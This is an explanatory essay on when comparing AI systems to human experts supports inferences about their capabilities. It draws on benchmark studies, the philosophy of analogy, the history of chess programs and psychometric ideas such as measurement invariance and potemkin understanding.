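# Reasoning by analogy about AI capabilities: when comparing AI to human experts is informative and when it misleads

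## What is being inferred when an AI is said to match human experts?

People often describe an artificial intelligence (AI) system's abilities by comparing it with human experts, for example by saying that it passes a bar exam or answers science questions as well as someone with a doctorate. Such a comparison reports a result on particular tasks, but readers usually infer more from it. They expect a person who passed the bar exam to be able to advise a client, and many expect the same of a machine with the same score. Whether that expectation is justified depends on what the machine's result is evidence for.

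Most such claims now concern language models, which are AI systems that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers begin with pre-training, in which they run billions or trillions of examples through a neural network and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections when the output is wrong. Post-training then refines the model for use. One method, reinforcement learning, scores the model's attempts and strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Developers rely on it in mathematics and programming, where answers can be right or wrong. No human expert learned a profession this way, so a model may match an expert's score without having learned what the expert had to learn along the way.

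A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for the phenomenon researchers want to measure. In the benchmark GSM8K, for instance, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the correct answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The score measures performance on the word problems, so a claim about reasoning is already an inference. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a request in ordinary language.

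A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people reached on a benchmark under stated conditions. Under the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), evaluators should report the number of people, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the test conditions. Few benchmarks report this much. Only 32.4% of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed included any comparison with people. *HumanVQA* (2026), an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text, found a human baseline in 49 of them and a time limit for the human participants in only one. A claim that an AI matches humans can therefore refer to people about whom the reader knows almost nothing.

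### Scores and capabilities

A capability is what a system can do across a range of tasks and conditions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that, unlike a person's height, a capability cannot be measured directly. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats it as a regularity in a model's behaviour that becomes meaningful only when researchers pool results from many similar conditions. A score, however, comes from one set of questions, usually in one wording.

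The wording of a question can determine whether a model answers it correctly. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded benchmark questions in several ways without changing their meaning, and tested more than twenty models on every version. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions on subjects from chemistry to law, the median model got 37% of the questions right in some wordings and wrong in others. On GSM8K the figure was between 20% and 24%.

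An average score can hide how dependably a model answers. Suppose one model answers half the questions correctly in every wording and the other half in none, while a second answers every question correctly in half its wordings. Both average 50%. Given five random rewordings of a randomly chosen question, the first model has a 50% chance of getting all five right and the same chance of getting at least one right. For the second, those chances are about 3% (0.5 to the fifth power) and 97%. Real models differ less starkly, but Faghih and colleagues found that the two criteria ranked the models in opposite orders in about half of 118 pairs with nearly equal averages. Many of the models were small by the standards of late 2026, so the study's percentages may not hold for the strongest systems. The distinction between succeeding sometimes and succeeding dependably still applies to them, and a claim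 that an AI "can do" something often leaves unclear which is meant.

### Three ways of getting from one task to another

Suppose there is good evidence that an AI matches human experts on task A, and the question is whether it also matches them on task B. At least three different arguments could support that inference, and people who discuss AI often treat them as one.

The argument from human patterns is that people who can do A can usually do B, so an AI that does A can also do B. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, describes why people make this inference so easily. We expect a person we call a sharp reasoner to do well at mathematics and complicated legal cases, and we also tend to credit that person with broad knowledge or a strong memory. Once a researcher reports that a model can "reason", readers expect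 the same of the model.

Licensing exams are a current example. Leading systems pass them in law and medicine, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and anyone who concludes that these systems could therefore practise law or medicine is relying on a pattern seen in people. *Position* (2025), a paper critical of giving AI systems such exams, describes an earlier case from 2023, in which OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's results on the law school admission test and other exams with the distribution of human scores. The inference from passing an exam to being able to practise rests on the unstated premise that whatever connects the two in people also connects them in the model. In people, both may depend on a shared underlying ability, or the same years of training may just teach both, and either connection could be missing in a model.

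The argument from track record uses the AI's own results: the system has succeeded at a series of tasks, a new task resembles them, so it will succeed at that one too. Researchers use this argument to forecast how long a task AI agents (models equipped with tools and set to pursue a goal over many steps) will be able to complete. Humans provide only the unit of measurement, since researchers rate each software task by how long it takes a human professional. Around the end of 2025, the best agents completed 30-minute tasks about 80% of the time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which that length had doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, 30 minutes becomes eight hours in 28 months. The report projected that agents would complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and of several days by 2030 if the trend held.

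This inference assumes that B resembles the recorded tasks in whatever makes a task hard for this system, and that the trend will continue. The same paper gave reasons to doubt the first assumption even within software. The test tasks lacked ordinary complications such as incomplete information, scarce resources or the need to coordinate with others, and there were few projections for other fields. The trend could also speed up or slow down, and by November 2026 the projection looked slow. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026) that an engineer at the AI company Anthropic had given the company's new model an empty folder and asked it to build a prototype operating system. The model directed more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days, and the result started up on a laptop with drivers, file storage and a login screen. One success doesn't establish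 a success rate, but this task was far larger than a 30-minute one.

The argument from pace is that because AI went from novice to expert in one field within a certain number of years, it will do the same in another field on a similar schedule. A prominent example is *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel writes that earlier in the year superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, had seemed at least most of a decade away. AI's progress in verifiable domains, where someone can check a result quickly and reliably, changed that estimate. Patel now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. This follows from the progress in mathematics only if whatever made that progress fast is also present in AI research and in every other field.

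Patel's essay argues from track record as well as pace, citing evidence that AI is already speeding up AI development, including an assessment that the evaluation organisation METR made after three months inside Anthropic. Yet when answering critics eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel rejected the idea that a system as impressive as OpenAI's GPT-6 must be able to automate all white-collar work, on the grounds that models still lack basic learning abilities that the work requires. It is consistent to accept one of these arguments and reject another, because they rest on different premises and evidence for one premise may not bear on the others.

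### From a failure to a missing ability

Each argument also runs in reverse, and sceptics about AI use the reversed forms at least as freely as enthusiasts use the originals.

The reverse argument from human patterns is that if an AI fails at B, it cannot really do A, whatever its score, because people who cannot do B cannot do A either. Someone unable to count the objects in a photograph, for example, would be unlikely to pass a graduate mathematics exam. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systems that solved graduate-level problems but miscounted objects in images, and agents that could write software but were disrupted by pop-up advertisements on websites. The counting failures matter to anyone who needs objects counted, but they cast doubt on a system's mathematics only if counting objects in a picture is a step towards mathematics for the machine, as it may well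 be for a child.

People also use track records in reverse, inferring from failed attempts, sometimes only one, that a system lacks an ability. Failure on one wording of a question is weak evidence of this. Faghih and colleagues found that for a median of 11.3% of MMLU questions, the model either failed on the original wording but succeeded on most rewordings, or succeeded on the original but failed on most rewordings. A correct answer to a hard problem shows that the model can sometimes solve it, unless the answer was in the training data. A wrong answer is less conclusive, because another wording, better tools or more computing time might have helped. This makes it hard to establish that a system cannot do something dangerous, a difficulty the *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises. Repeated failure across many wordings and conditions, however, can justify the inference that an ability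 is missing.

People sometimes take slow progress in one field as a reason to expect slow progress in others, or assume that a present limit will last. Household robots have lagged far behind software, but nobody could have used the state of robotics to predict how fast AI would improve at programming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence ends in late 2025, listed mathematics and science problems requiring novel insight among the things that most experts agreed AI could not do. By November 2026, AI had solved several famous open problems in mathematics. The report did not present its list as a forecast, and a reader who treated it as one would have been wrong within the year.

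### Jaggedness

Researchers call this kind of profile jagged, meaning that an AI's abilities are uneven when tasks are ordered by how hard people find them. If we instead ordered tasks by how hard they are for a language model, human abilities would look uneven too, since an ordinary adult can tidy a kitchen but cannot read a thousand pages in a minute.

In April 2025, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, called the best models of the time a "Jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence), superhuman in some areas but unreliable enough in others that it often took a human expert to tell which was which (quoted in Willison, 2025). He returned to the term in November 2026, after using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he takes AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks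 that can be done on a computer, and judges that the new model "almost" qualifies.

Mollick set the model tasks in very different fields. He asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a games console, a job for which he could find no public instructions. It read the code of the keyboard's control programs and produced six games that worked on the first try. When he asked it to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales representatives about planned park and water projects before they went out to bid, with first issues based on the public agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had handed in the plan. According to 凤凰网, an empirical paper in his own field seemed on first reading to exceed what he expects of a second-year doctoral student. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is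 the New Bazooka*, called the research interesting and useful.

The most telling trial used a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading. Mollick asked the model for a version that would be fun and teach people about poetry. It built a website covering 35 major works, annotated with what Auden had written about them elsewhere, which Mollick thinks would have taken people months. He checked the site himself and with other AI systems and found no major errors. But the first version was "accurate and joyless", a fifteen-week course with tests, and the next was a childish game that involved ringing bells. The site also explained confidently why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, without taking account of Auden's own remarks. The model fixed each of these faults in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but found none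 of them unprompted.

A human scholar who could do the research would very probably have seen that the course was dull, and the argument from human patterns assumes that abilities are linked in this way. Mollick is unsure whether the episode shows a weakness in the model, a difference in taste or his own failure to say what he wanted. He also tried each task only once, chose the tasks himself and had no human baseline, and his verdicts are most credible where he is an expert. He stopped the business experiment before finding out whether the model could run the company it had planned, and he suspects that it could not yet do so consistently on its own.

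### What depends on the inference

Much of the practical use of AI depends on inferences like these. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and organisations use them to judge whether it can automate particular tasks. Overestimating or underestimating what a system can do can cause harm. A hospital that treats diagnostic accuracy on simulated cases as readiness for the ward may harm patients. Developers faced the risk of underestimating their models in 2025, when the models' scientific knowledge had improved so much that several developers could no longer rule out that a model might help a novice build a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that they released those models with additional safeguards, without proof that the danger was real.

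Hiring raises a less dramatic version of the same problem. An employer who stops recruiting junior writers because a model produces good paragraphs is assuming that the model can also do the rest of a junior writer's job, or that nobody needs it done. Early evidence in the same report shows no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) notes, in introducing an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, that how closely people need to supervise these systems also depends on the same question.

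Regulators do not yet have settled evaluation methods. In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for public comments on draft guidance for benchmark tests of language models. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

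## What makes an argument by analogy strong or weak?

Someone who infers that an AI can do a lawyer's work because it passed the bar exam is arguing by analogy. They infer one similarity between two things from another. Philosophers have studied such arguments since Aristotle. The better-known case is the source, S, and the case in question is the target, T. S resembles T in certain known respects and has a further feature Q, so T plausibly has Q, or something like it. In this example, the source is a human lawyer, the target is a language model, the known resemblance is a passing score, and Q is the ability to advise a client.

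Both good and bad analogies fit this form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for drawing such inferences, or even a plausible candidate. Philosophers have had more success identifying what to consider when judging an analogy.

### Likenesses between cases and connections within them

In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes sorted the features of the two cases into groups. The positive analogy consists of the features they are known to share, and the negative analogy consists of their known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. Q starts in the neutral analogy, and the argument is meant to show that it belongs in the positive analogy.

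The philosopher of science Mary Hesse arranged these features in a table in 1966, with a column for each case. Her simplest example, as Bartha (2015) presents it in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, is about whether there are humans on the moon. The Earth's column lists a spherical shape, an atmosphere and humans, while the moon's lists a spherical shape, no atmosphere and a question mark for humans.

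Hesse called the likenesses and differences between the columns horizontal relations. Vertical relations run down a column and connect the features of a single case, usually as cause and effect. On Earth, having an atmosphere is connected with having humans, because humans need to breathe, but being spherical is not. The one likeness in the table therefore gives the analogy almost no support, and the one difference is close to decisive against it. We could not have learned this from the horizontal relations alone.

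### Why counting likenesses fails

Counting similarities and differences is an appealing but imperfect way to judge an analogy. Textbooks still offer the guideline that an argument gets stronger with more similarities and weaker with more differences. This goes slightly further than John Stuart Mill's claim in *A System of Logic* (1843) that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion.

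In 1964 the philosopher Peter Achinstein gave a counterexample to the rule of counting similarities. He compared the relation "has the same colour as" among swans with the relation "is congruent with" (equal in length) among line segments. The two relations share several logical properties. Every swan has the same colour as itself. If one swan matches a second, the second matches the first, and if the second also matches a third, so does the first. The same is true of segments and their lengths. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that segments of the same length probably do too. The counting rule still gives that conclusion some support, because the shared properties are real similarities.

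Mill could fairly answer that he had set aside resemblances known to be irrelevant, but then assessing an analogy depends far more on judging relevance than on counting resemblances.

A similarity can even count against an analogy's conclusion. For example, one might argue that simple organisms may live on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars is colder today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, ancient Mars was probably the better place for life, because freezing temperatures hinder it. Similarities between a language model and a professional call for the same caution. Both may write fluent memos, cite precedents and explain their reasoning when asked, but however long the list, each similarity matters only through its connection to the ability in question.

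### What kind of connection?

Hesse set three requirements for an acceptable analogy, and each has counterexamples. The first is that the two cases share observable properties, as an echo and a reflection do. Analogies in mathematics can't meet this requirement, because mathematical objects have no observable properties. Physicists have also often drawn analogies between systems whose equations have the same form. For example, the law relating voltage to current in a wire has the same form as the law relating pressure to flow in a pipe, though a wire doesn't look much like a pipe.

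She also required a causal connection between the known similarities and the inferred feature. Benjamin Franklin's 1749 prediction that pointed metal would attract lightning did not meet this requirement, but it was correct. Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he inferred that it would also attract lightning. He knew that the twelve properties and the attraction occurred together in the fluid, but he knew of no cause linking them.

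A causal connection in the source is not enough either. The philosopher John Norton gives the example of the ether in *The Material Theory of Induction*. Sound and water waves need a medium to carry them, and nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light waves need one too. The connection was real in the cases they knew, but light can travel without a medium.

Finally, Hesse ruled out analogies in which the cases differ in some essential respect, but whether a difference is essential depends on what we are trying to infer. Physicists had modelled heat as a fluid, and in her view the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids. In geometry, though, an analogy between flat figures and solids can suggest a good conjecture even though the two differ deeply. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the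 square has the largest area, so perhaps the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area, which turns out to be true.

Paul Bartha, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, replaces these requirements with two of his own. The arguer must state the connection that holds in the source, which may be causal, statistical, mathematical or another kind. There must also be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target.

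*Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) illustrates this with rectangles. If the sides are x and y and the perimeter is fixed, then x + y equals a constant c, and the area is x(c − x). Calculus shows that the area is largest when x is c/2, which makes the rectangle a square. This proof relies on a formula for area, a fixed perimeter and a method for finding a maximum. For boxes, the counterparts are a formula for volume, a fixed surface area and a version of the same method for functions of two variables. Because each thing the proof relies on has a counterpart, the difference in dimensions does not count against the conjecture that a cube has the largest volume.

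### Worth investigating or probable?

Bartha turns the two demands into a test based on critical factors, the features that play an essential part in the source's connection. At least one critical factor must have a known counterpart in the target, and none may be known to lack one. If an argument passes, its conclusion is a serious possibility and worth investigating.

Calling the conclusion of an analogy "plausible" can mean that it is probable or only that it deserves attention, which is a much weaker claim. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that since other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does, it was not unreasonable to think that they might be inhabited. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susan Stebbing found this argument "not unplausible" because Reid had concluded so little, while Mill appears to have rejected it because people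 knew so little about the planets. They can both be right if Stebbing was judging whether the idea deserved attention and Mill was judging whether anyone had grounds to believe it.

Bartha's test doesn't count a critical factor against an argument if we know nothing about that factor, so an argument can pass largely because nobody has studied the target. That ignorance is still a good reason not to assign the conclusion a high probability.

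The distinction matters for decisions about AI. If an analogy only makes it worth investigating whether a model can advise clients, it justifies a trial with supervised cases, but not replacing the lawyers. When the ability is dangerous, though, a serious possibility may be enough to justify a developer testing for it or adding safeguards in the meantime.

### Local facts

Norton doubts that any list of conditions can separate strong analogies from weak ones. The dark depressions that Galileo saw on the moon resembled seas, lines on Mars resembled canals, and whales resemble fish. All these likenesses fit the standard form of an argument by analogy, yet they invite false conclusions. A valid form in deductive logic never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Norton argues that refining the form of analogy will not produce anything comparable, because each refinement leaves some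 part of the judgement to intuition. In his view, a particular fact that covers both cases justifies an analogical inference. He calls it the fact of analogy, and scientists have to establish it separately for each inference.

Norton's clearest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon, announced in 1610. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light appear in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and then grow until they joined it. Mountain tops on Earth catch the sunrise in the same way while the plains below are still dark. Galileo inferred that the moon has mountains too, and used the geometry of triangles to estimate that the highest was about four miles high. Norton points out that the inference depends on straight rays of sunlight casting the shadows in both places, not on the moon being like the Earth in general. Galileo could equally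 have used the example of a person's head turning towards a lantern, since the tip of the nose lights up first.

Another of Norton's examples is the Reynolds analogy, from engineering. When hot gas flows through a cooler pipe, friction slows it and the walls draw off its heat. Friction is easy to measure and heat transfer is hard, so engineers measure the friction and use a simple equation to infer the heat transfer. They found by experiment that the equation is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for smooth flow. People who use AI benchmarks also try to infer something hard to measure, such as performance at work, from something easy to measure, but few of them know under which conditions the inference holds.

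Bartha agrees with Norton that there is no universal rule, and accepts that nearly every analogy that succeeds turns out to rest on some fact uniting the two cases. But he objects that people often have to judge an analogy before anyone knows that fact. A mathematician reaches the general theorem covering rectangles, boxes and their higher-dimensional relatives by pursuing the analogy, so the theorem cannot be what justified the pursuit. In the nineteenth century, some physicists suggested that atoms emit light at particular frequencies much as a tuning fork gives out particular notes, and looked for whole-number ratios among the frequencies. Only the analogy supported the idea, which proved wrong. Bartha thinks it was still reasonable to look, whereas on Norton's account the physicists had no warrant for the inference.

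Claims about AI are usually at the stage Bartha describes, since nobody has an established theory of what a language model and a lawyer must have in common for both to give good advice. His test is a sensible way to decide which claims to check, but Norton's demand for a fact about both cases seems the right standard for deciding which to rely on.

### Chess, from 1958 to Deep Blue

In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In this analogy, the source is a human chess master, the target is the machine, and Q is the rest of the human intellect.

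In *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016) combined the results of many studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 between the two in people, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that about 6% of the variation in chess skill goes with variation in cognitive ability. For fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, the correlation was 0.32 in young players but only 0.11 in adults. It was also lower among players with an official ranking, at 0.14, though ranked players may differ less in ability.

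Chess players score, on average, about half a standard deviation higher than non-players in overall cognitive ability, according to *Does Far Transfer Exist?* If scores follow a bell curve, the average player outscores roughly 69% of non-players. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* raises the possibility that people with greater cognitive ability are more likely to take up chess and excel at it, which could explain the difference even if chess doesn't improve cognitive ability.

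These figures measure how differences between people correlate, so they miss any ability that all those people share. A grandmaster can hold a conversation, plan a journey and learn a new card game, but so can almost everyone who plays chess badly. We expect these abilities in a grandmaster because grandmasters are human adults, and their skill at chess adds little evidence. We can't assume the same background in a machine, so we would have to infer these abilities from its chess alone.

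Newell, Shaw and Simon had a better reason for their suggestion than a correlation. Claude Shannon had estimated in 1950 that chess has about 10^120 possible games, far too many for any player to work through. People consider only a few promising moves, and choosing those moves takes judgement, planning and learning from experience, which people also use outside chess. The three researchers thought that a machine would have to be selective too, and designed their own program to propose moves that served goals such as controlling the centre. If strong chess had required human-like selection, a strong chess machine would have been evidence of more general abilities.

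Deep Blue, a computer built by IBM, showed that it did not. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match of six games. It could not examine every continuation either, but it examined up to 200 million positions a second on chips designed for chess, and scored them with a formula that its engineers had developed with advice from grandmasters. It could afford to consider vast numbers of moves that no strong player would look at. Set out as a Hesse table, the argument changes between the two dates:

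| Human chess master (source) | Chess machine (target) | Status in 1958 | Status in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays at master level | Plays at master level | Positive, by supposition | Positive |
| Looks ahead through moves and replies | Looks ahead through moves and replies | Positive | Positive |
| Considers a few moves, chosen by judgement | Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second | Neutral | Negative |
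| Learned chess with abilities that also serve elsewhere | Engineers and grandmasters supplied Deep Blue's chess knowledge | Neutral | Negative |
| Can reason, plan and learn outside chess | Deep Blue could only play chess | Neutral: the feature inferred | Negative |

The vertical relation in the left-hand column runs from the third and fourth rows to the others. Selective judgement and general learning ability enable a person to play chess well and to do much else. In 1958 nobody knew whether a successful machine would share them, so the argument passed Bartha's test and the idea was worth pursuing. By 1997 it was known that Deep Blue, the machine that had succeeded, had neither. The likenesses in the first two rows remained, and Deep Blue played very well, but its victory did not support the conclusion.

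A sceptic could go wrong by relying on the same connection between chess and general intelligence that had made Newell, Shaw and Simon hopeful. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and not be only a chess player. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, proved him wrong too. But its victory did not show that machines could never have general intelligence. When an analogy fails, we lose one reason to believe its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true.

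### Asking what produces success

The chess case suggests asking what produces success in the source, whether the same thing also produces the further ability, and whether it is present in the target. The answers can support an inference as well as defeat it. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The same procedure, run separately for each game, also mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaZero's strength at chess came from self-play under exact rules with a clear result at the end, and the other games offered the same conditions. This was good reason to expect the method to work for more board games of that kind, but no reason to expect it to produce a program that could advise a client.

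Language models are a harder case than either program. One model can draft a contract and write software, and its training text covers nearly every profession, so whatever helps it succeed at one task may well help with others. When such a model passes the bar exam, we need to know how much it relied on recalling similar questions and how much on reasoning about the law, because recall would be much less useful for a client with a new problem. We cannot determine this from the score alone, but we can calculate how much the score should change our expectations under different assumptions about how the model achieved it.

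## Why can the same exam score mean less for an AI than for a person?

A licensing exam tests only a small part of the job. According to the law review article *The Bar Exam*, 41 US jurisdictions have adopted the Uniform Bar Examination, which consists of multiple-choice questions, essays and short written tasks. *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing*, by Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman, lists some things a two-day written exam cannot test: counselling clients, investigating facts, researching novel issues and negotiating with opponents. Examiners assume that people who do well on the tested part can do the rest or learn it.

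The ability a test is meant to measure is what psychologists call a construct. For the bar exam, the construct is legal competence, which nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out relevant parts of the construct, and according to Merritt and colleagues, the bar exam leaves out a great deal.

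Even in people, the link between the exam and the job may be weak. *Putting the Bar to the Test* compared the bar exam results of new lawyers in Nevada with ratings of their work by supervisors, peers and judges. According to the law school UC Law SF, the study covered 524 lawyers and concluded that the exam falls short as a "robust indicator" of a good lawyer. But everyone in the study already had a licence, so it could not show whether people who failed the exam would have done the job much worse.

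An exam for people can also leave out skills that nearly every candidate has. The bar exam doesn't test whether a candidate can remember what a client said an hour ago or knows not to make up a precedent, but we can't take either for granted in an AI. In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented.

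### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 30% of the people who take an exam can advise clients well, and that 90% of that group pass, compared with 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 candidates, 270 of the 300 who can advise clients well pass, and so do 70 of the other 700. So 270 of the 340 people who pass, or about 79%, can advise clients well.

Now suppose an AI takes the exam, and we again start with a 30% chance that it can advise clients. It has a 95% chance of passing if it can and an 80% chance if it cannot. Among 1,000 such AIs, we would expect 285 to pass with the ability and 560 to pass without it. Only 285 of the 845 that pass, or about 34%, can advise clients, so the pass barely changes our estimate.

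If *a* is the probability of passing with the ability and *b* the probability of passing without it, the chance that a candidate who passed has the ability is 0.3*a* / (0.3*a* + 0.7*b*). This chance depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is 9 for the person and about 1.2 for the AI. The AI is more likely than the person to pass, but its pass is much weaker evidence that it has the ability.

A higher mark is good evidence of an ability only if systems with the ability get such marks much more often than systems without it. Passing several exams may not add much evidence either, because if an AI passes one exam through familiarity with that type of question, it will probably pass the next for the same reason.

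### How an AI can pass without the ability

*b* might be as high as 0.8 for several reasons. The most familiar is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them. Human candidates also prepare with old questions, and Merritt and colleagues complain that the bar exam favours people who can afford commercial courses and eight to ten weeks of full-time study. But a model's training data can include far more practice material than anyone could read in that time, and outsiders often can't check what it included. When Melanie Mitchell discussed the problem in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024), OpenAI had released no information about the training data of its most advanced models.

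Bean and colleagues point out that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. Researchers who spend years trying to improve on a popular benchmark also end up keeping the techniques that happen to suit it, which has a similar effect. Models did significantly worse on new word problems similar to those in GSM8K than on the originals. Bean and colleagues think contamination probably explains the drop.

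A model may also have seen many questions that call for the same pattern of reasoning, without having seen the test itself. Mitchell suggests that models sometimes rely on such patterns instead of reasoning more abstractly. This may work well on an exam, where the examiner has already picked out the relevant facts, but badly with a client who tells a long story out of order.

An AI can also score well by using cues unrelated to the ability being tested. Mitchell describes a system that identified skin cancers in photographs partly by whether they included a ruler, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. Another system did well on a test of logical inference by learning which keywords tended to go with which answers. Language models may be better than any earlier system at finding such associations, including ones too subtle for the question writers to notice.

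Finally, a model might reason well about the law and still be bad at advising clients, perhaps because it answers the question it was asked without finding out what else happened. Such a model would pass the exam legitimately, but this also raises *b*, and keeping the exam questions secret would not lower it.

### When a test works differently in two populations

The exam in the example lacks measurement invariance. A test has this property across two populations if test-takers with the same level of the ability being tested have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever population they come from. A person and an AI who are both unable to advise clients should then be equally likely to pass, but in the example the person has a 10% chance and the AI has an 80% chance.

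Researchers usually check for invariance with a statistical model of each question. Sühr and colleagues give a simple version:

X = α + λξ + ε

In the equation X = α + λξ + ε, X is the score on one question, ξ is the test-taker's true level of the trait, the loading λ is how strongly the score depends on that trait, α is a constant, and ε is noise. Researchers estimate λ and α separately in each population. If either differs between populations, the same score can correspond to different levels of the trait.

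In the paper's example, one item on a personality test asks how far people agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things, which should reflect open-mindedness. The item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 when GPT-4 took the test 100 times. Squaring each loading gives the share of the variation in answers that open-mindedness accounts for, which is about 36% for people but only about 6% for GPT-4.

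This comparison is not conclusive. The human figures come from differences between 470 people, while the GPT-4 figures come from differences between repeated runs of one model, and those differences may be mostly random. Sühr and colleagues also had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 answered them the same way every time, and they accept that treating one model as a population is disputable. The result may not apply to exams, because a personality test has no right answers.

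*Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023) compared ChatGPT with students on a physics test about graphs of motion. ChatGPT got some questions right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, while the students' results on each question were more mixed. On some questions it chose the same option more than 75% of the time, while no option was that popular among students. We would expect one system to be more consistent than a class of different people. But the questions ChatGPT tended to get right or wrong also differed markedly from those that students did, which consistency alone doesn't explain.

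Exam questions can have a similar order of difficulty for people and models even when the level of difficulty differs. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes attempts to test new exam questions on language models instead of students. In one case, the models' answers put the questions in roughly the right order, but the difficulty estimates had a typical error of 1.90 on a scale where the questions ranged only from −2 to 2. In another, ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 questions. Knowing which of two questions people find harder may therefore help predict which one a model will miss, but not how often it will miss it.

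Even among AI models, translating a test can be enough to change what its scores mean. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looked for questions whose difficulty changed in translation, after accounting for each model's overall ability. In a set of grade-school mathematics problems, an average of 48.3% of the questions worked differently from their English versions. For the MMLU exam questions, the average was 31.8%, but the figure reached 69% in Swahili. A model that has passed an exam in English may therefore need another test before anyone relies on it in Swahili.

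### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that a test might work for people and not for machines because the two can make different mistakes. People misunderstand most concepts in only a few ways, so a teacher can choose a few questions that catch every misunderstanding. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

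The paper formally defines an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant piece of text as a valid or invalid use of the concept. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions that no interpretation in F_h except *f*\* gets entirely right. A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly therefore understands the concept.

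The same questions work for language models if F_l, the set of interpretations that models can have, contains nothing outside F_h, the set that people can have. But if models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do, a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly said that they didn't rhyme.

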